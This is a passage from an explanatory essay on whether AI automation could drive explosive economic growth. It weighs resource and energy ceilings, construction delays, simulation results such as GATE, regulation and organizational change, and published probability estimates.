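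If machines do all the work, growth accelerates as long as the returns to research, r, exceed the share of income that goes to resources, as in Kremer's model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same condition in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If r is 0.32, resources would have to earn about a third of all income to stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek report that resources earn less than 5% and that this share is not rising noticeably.

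These results assume that other inputs can always make up for a lack of the resource. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, the resource caps output, just as tasks that only people can do would. With a 5% share, the cap is 20 times present output at σ = 0.5 and 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. Technology that gets more out of each hectare or kilowatt-hour raises the cap, but long-run output could still grow no faster than the resource's supply and the efficiency of its use combined. The resource's share of income would climb towards 100% as output neared the cap. Its low and stable share today is therefore good evidence that no such cap is near, though it doesn't show how well technology would keep up if output grew ten times as fast.

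Minerals are less likely than energy to be the binding constraint. The rare-earth metals used in electronics, for example, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could keep mining and refining them. Trammell and Korinek put present energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. The table starts from that fraction and assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

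| Ceiling on energy use, as a share of surface sunlight | Increase from today | Doublings | Years at 30% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50-fold | 5.6 | 15 | 132 |
| 10% | 500-fold | 9.0 | 24 | 210 |
| 100% | 5,000-fold | 12.3 | 32 | 288 |

Even the 1% ceiling leaves room for 15 years of growth at ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use a higher figure for present energy use and a lower one for sunlight, which leaves room for only about a thousandfold increase, but at 30% growth the difference amounts to only six years. If energy use per unit of output fell by 10% a year, the economy would take 25 years instead of 15 to reach 1% of sunlight.

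A hyperbolically growing economy would do most of its accelerating before it reached the ceiling. With B at 0.5 and growth starting at 3% a year, output would pass 50 times its present level after 57 years, when it would be growing by 21% a year. It would become infinite after 67 years.

Land allows a similar expansion. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so they could grow 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year, but only by replacing every farm and forest. People would presumably object long before that, and environmental damage could stop or reverse growth, as in Roodman's simulation of a resource collapse.

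An input that nobody has thought of might also run short. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. From this, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. A single event is very weak evidence for this estimate, and they settle on a substantially lower probability after looking at land, energy and capital individually.

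### Time to build

An economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, grows at the rate s·A if nothing wears out, where s is the share of output invested and A is how much a machine produces in a year. If each machine takes T years to build, the machines that start work today were paid for by the smaller economy of T years ago. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = s·A·e^(−g·T)

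With T at two years, the effect is as follows (all rates are compounded continuously).

| Growth rate with no delay | Growth rate with a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 100% | 43% |
| 300% | 72% |

The delay has little effect on growth at today's rates but slows explosive growth a great deal. Better machines still raise the growth rate, but by less and less. A delay of this length therefore makes growth of several hundred per cent a year very hard to reach, though 30% a year remains possible.

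Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Clinical trials often take longer, and more money doesn't make patients recover or relapse sooner. These trials slow progress in medicine but don't delay work in other sectors, such as building power stations.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the world has already come fairly close to the necessary pace. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would require only twice China's best rate, and AI would help with the building. But China could copy factories and buy machines that richer countries had already developed, and the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy.

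Rapid building is also expensive, and people have to give up consumption to pay for it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation of the world economy that includes both costs. A planner divides each year's output among consumption, computing power, ordinary capital, and research on chips and software to make people as well off as possible over time. More computing power lets AI do more tasks. In the standard settings, expanding the stock of ordinary capital by 30% in one year adds 15% to the cost of the new capital, and doubling the stock adds 50%. The cost of adding computing power rises even more steeply.

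*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models an economy in which a planner invests enormous amounts. It reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50–70%. The paper then adds three obstacles: companies can't capture the full value of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers can't change jobs. With these obstacles, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

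The standard version of the simulation gets the timing wrong. It has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive, while the IMF expects 3.1% for 2026. The simulation's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Accounting for investors' doubts and for research value they don't capture lowers the initial share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the simulation leaves out.

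Epoch AI notes that AI systems in its GATE simulation can replace people at any task without robots or other equipment. In the standard settings, natural resources have a share of zero, so the results don't account for resource limits. Both assumptions favor faster growth, but GATE also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. GATE is therefore most useful for the narrower conclusion that the cost of building quickly doesn't by itself prevent an explosion.

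GATE also limits how good chips and software can become, and these limits can slow progress long before energy runs short. Each limit reduces progress in proportion to the share of possible doublings already used. In the standard settings, software can improve 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, so after six or seven doublings the same research effort brings half as much progress as it would without a limit.

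The same rule applies to the software-only loop. Suppose that r is 1.2 and λ is one. Progress keeps accelerating if software can improve without limit, but if it can improve at most 10,000-fold, progress is never more than 11% faster than at the start and begins to slow after a 25-fold improvement. GATE allows limits from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. Progress slows from the first day at the lowest limit and peaks at 2.6 times its starting pace at the highest. Nobody knows where the limit lies, or whether progress slows steadily on the way to it, so an r slightly above one is weak evidence for a lasting software explosion.

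### Laws, habits and organizations

Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in hospitals or courts, or let copyright owners block the use of their data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to keep them up for decades, in most of the world, while the gains from breaking them were huge and the cost of training a given AI system kept falling. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and by the 1840s England had repealed them.

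England's attempt to keep other countries from using its machines resembles only some kinds of regulation. A rule about AI in hospitals restricts what a country does at home. Countries enforce many such rules for generations, and each can keep part of the economy slow without any international agreement.

People might also prefer to keep some work for themselves. Spectators still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Or AI systems might be too unreliable to work unsupervised. In the models, all these cases have the same effect as a law, because people keep a certain share of tasks. The table gives the one-time gain if machines do everything else in unlimited amounts and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. It also gives the longest time over which that gain could sustain average growth of 30% a year.

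| Share of tasks kept for people | Gain in output, σ = 1/3 | Longest time at 30% a year | Gain in output, σ = 0.2 | Longest time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 17 years | 42-fold | 14 years |
| 10% | 32-fold | 13 years | 18-fold | 11 years |
| 25% | 8-fold | 8 years | 6-fold | 7 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu call σ = 1/3 conservative, but Jones and Tonetti have since used 0.3 and then 0.2. Even at 0.2 the gain is very large, so the outcome depends mainly on how fast it arrives. If people keep 10% of tasks and the gain arrives over 30 years, growth averages 12% a year at σ = 1/3 and 10% at σ = 0.2. Both rates are far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

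AI could well change the economy and society slowly even if its abilities keep improving quickly and it automates AI research, because its effects can arrive only as fast as people and organizations change how they work. AI also does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and much of what organizations do is open-ended.

The small effect of AI on productivity so far fits this view. The view would hold less well if new companies could run almost entirely on AI, since they would have no old routines to change and could take customers from slower rivals. But even these companies would need permits, buildings and customers' trust. The need for organizational change therefore seems more likely to spread the gains over decades than to prevent them, and the table shows that spreading them out that long is enough to keep growth below 30% a year.

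### Two estimates of the probability

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He mainly argues that AI able to replace workers would let labour increase with output again, as it did before richer families began having fewer children. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively puts the probability of such growth at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

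Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", given AI that can do nearly all work, and think a probability below 20% unreasonably low. One of their arguments doesn't need any new ideas. If virtual workers are as productive as American ones and cost c dollars each, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ $150,000·s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output invested. They estimate that in 2023 a chip able to match the brain's computing would have cost about $15,000 per virtual worker, including electricity. Growth would then be explosive if people invested at least 20% of output, which is an ordinary rate.

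The brain's computing power is very uncertain, however. At the high end of the estimates, a virtual worker would cost $150,000, and explosive growth would require investing all output. Falling chip prices would make up this tenfold difference in about eight years. Robots are a more serious difficulty. According to one source, an industrial robot system cost around $100,000. If every virtual worker needed one, explosive growth would require investing about 83% of output. At an investment rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, a worker and robot together could cost at most about $40,000.

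Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They don't combine the probabilities as if they were independent, because one cause could remove several obstacles at once. If AI is very good at solving problems, for example, it will probably find ways around shortages of both energy and labour. Conversely, if AI is less useful than expected, investment will be lower and regulation easier to keep in place. The final figure is a judgement about how these possibilities balance, and the models don't determine it.

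Later work by the same people has not produced a firmer estimate. Davidson's more recent percentages, such as the 50% chance Forethought gives the software loop, concern AI progress rather than output. Potlogea and Ho say their simulations made them expect explosive growth in a wider range of circumstances than before. They consider a probability of explosive growth by 2100 below 1% or above 99% badly calibrated. They also say confident sceptics dominate the economics profession, which is their impression rather than a survey result.

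Economists' published forecasts are much lower. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by less than 2% in total over ten years, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief, writing for the OECD in 2024, estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. But both sets of figures could be right, because these forecasts cover roughly a decade in which AI does a limited part of the work, while the 30% and 50% figures cover the rest of the century and depend on AI that can do nearly all of it.
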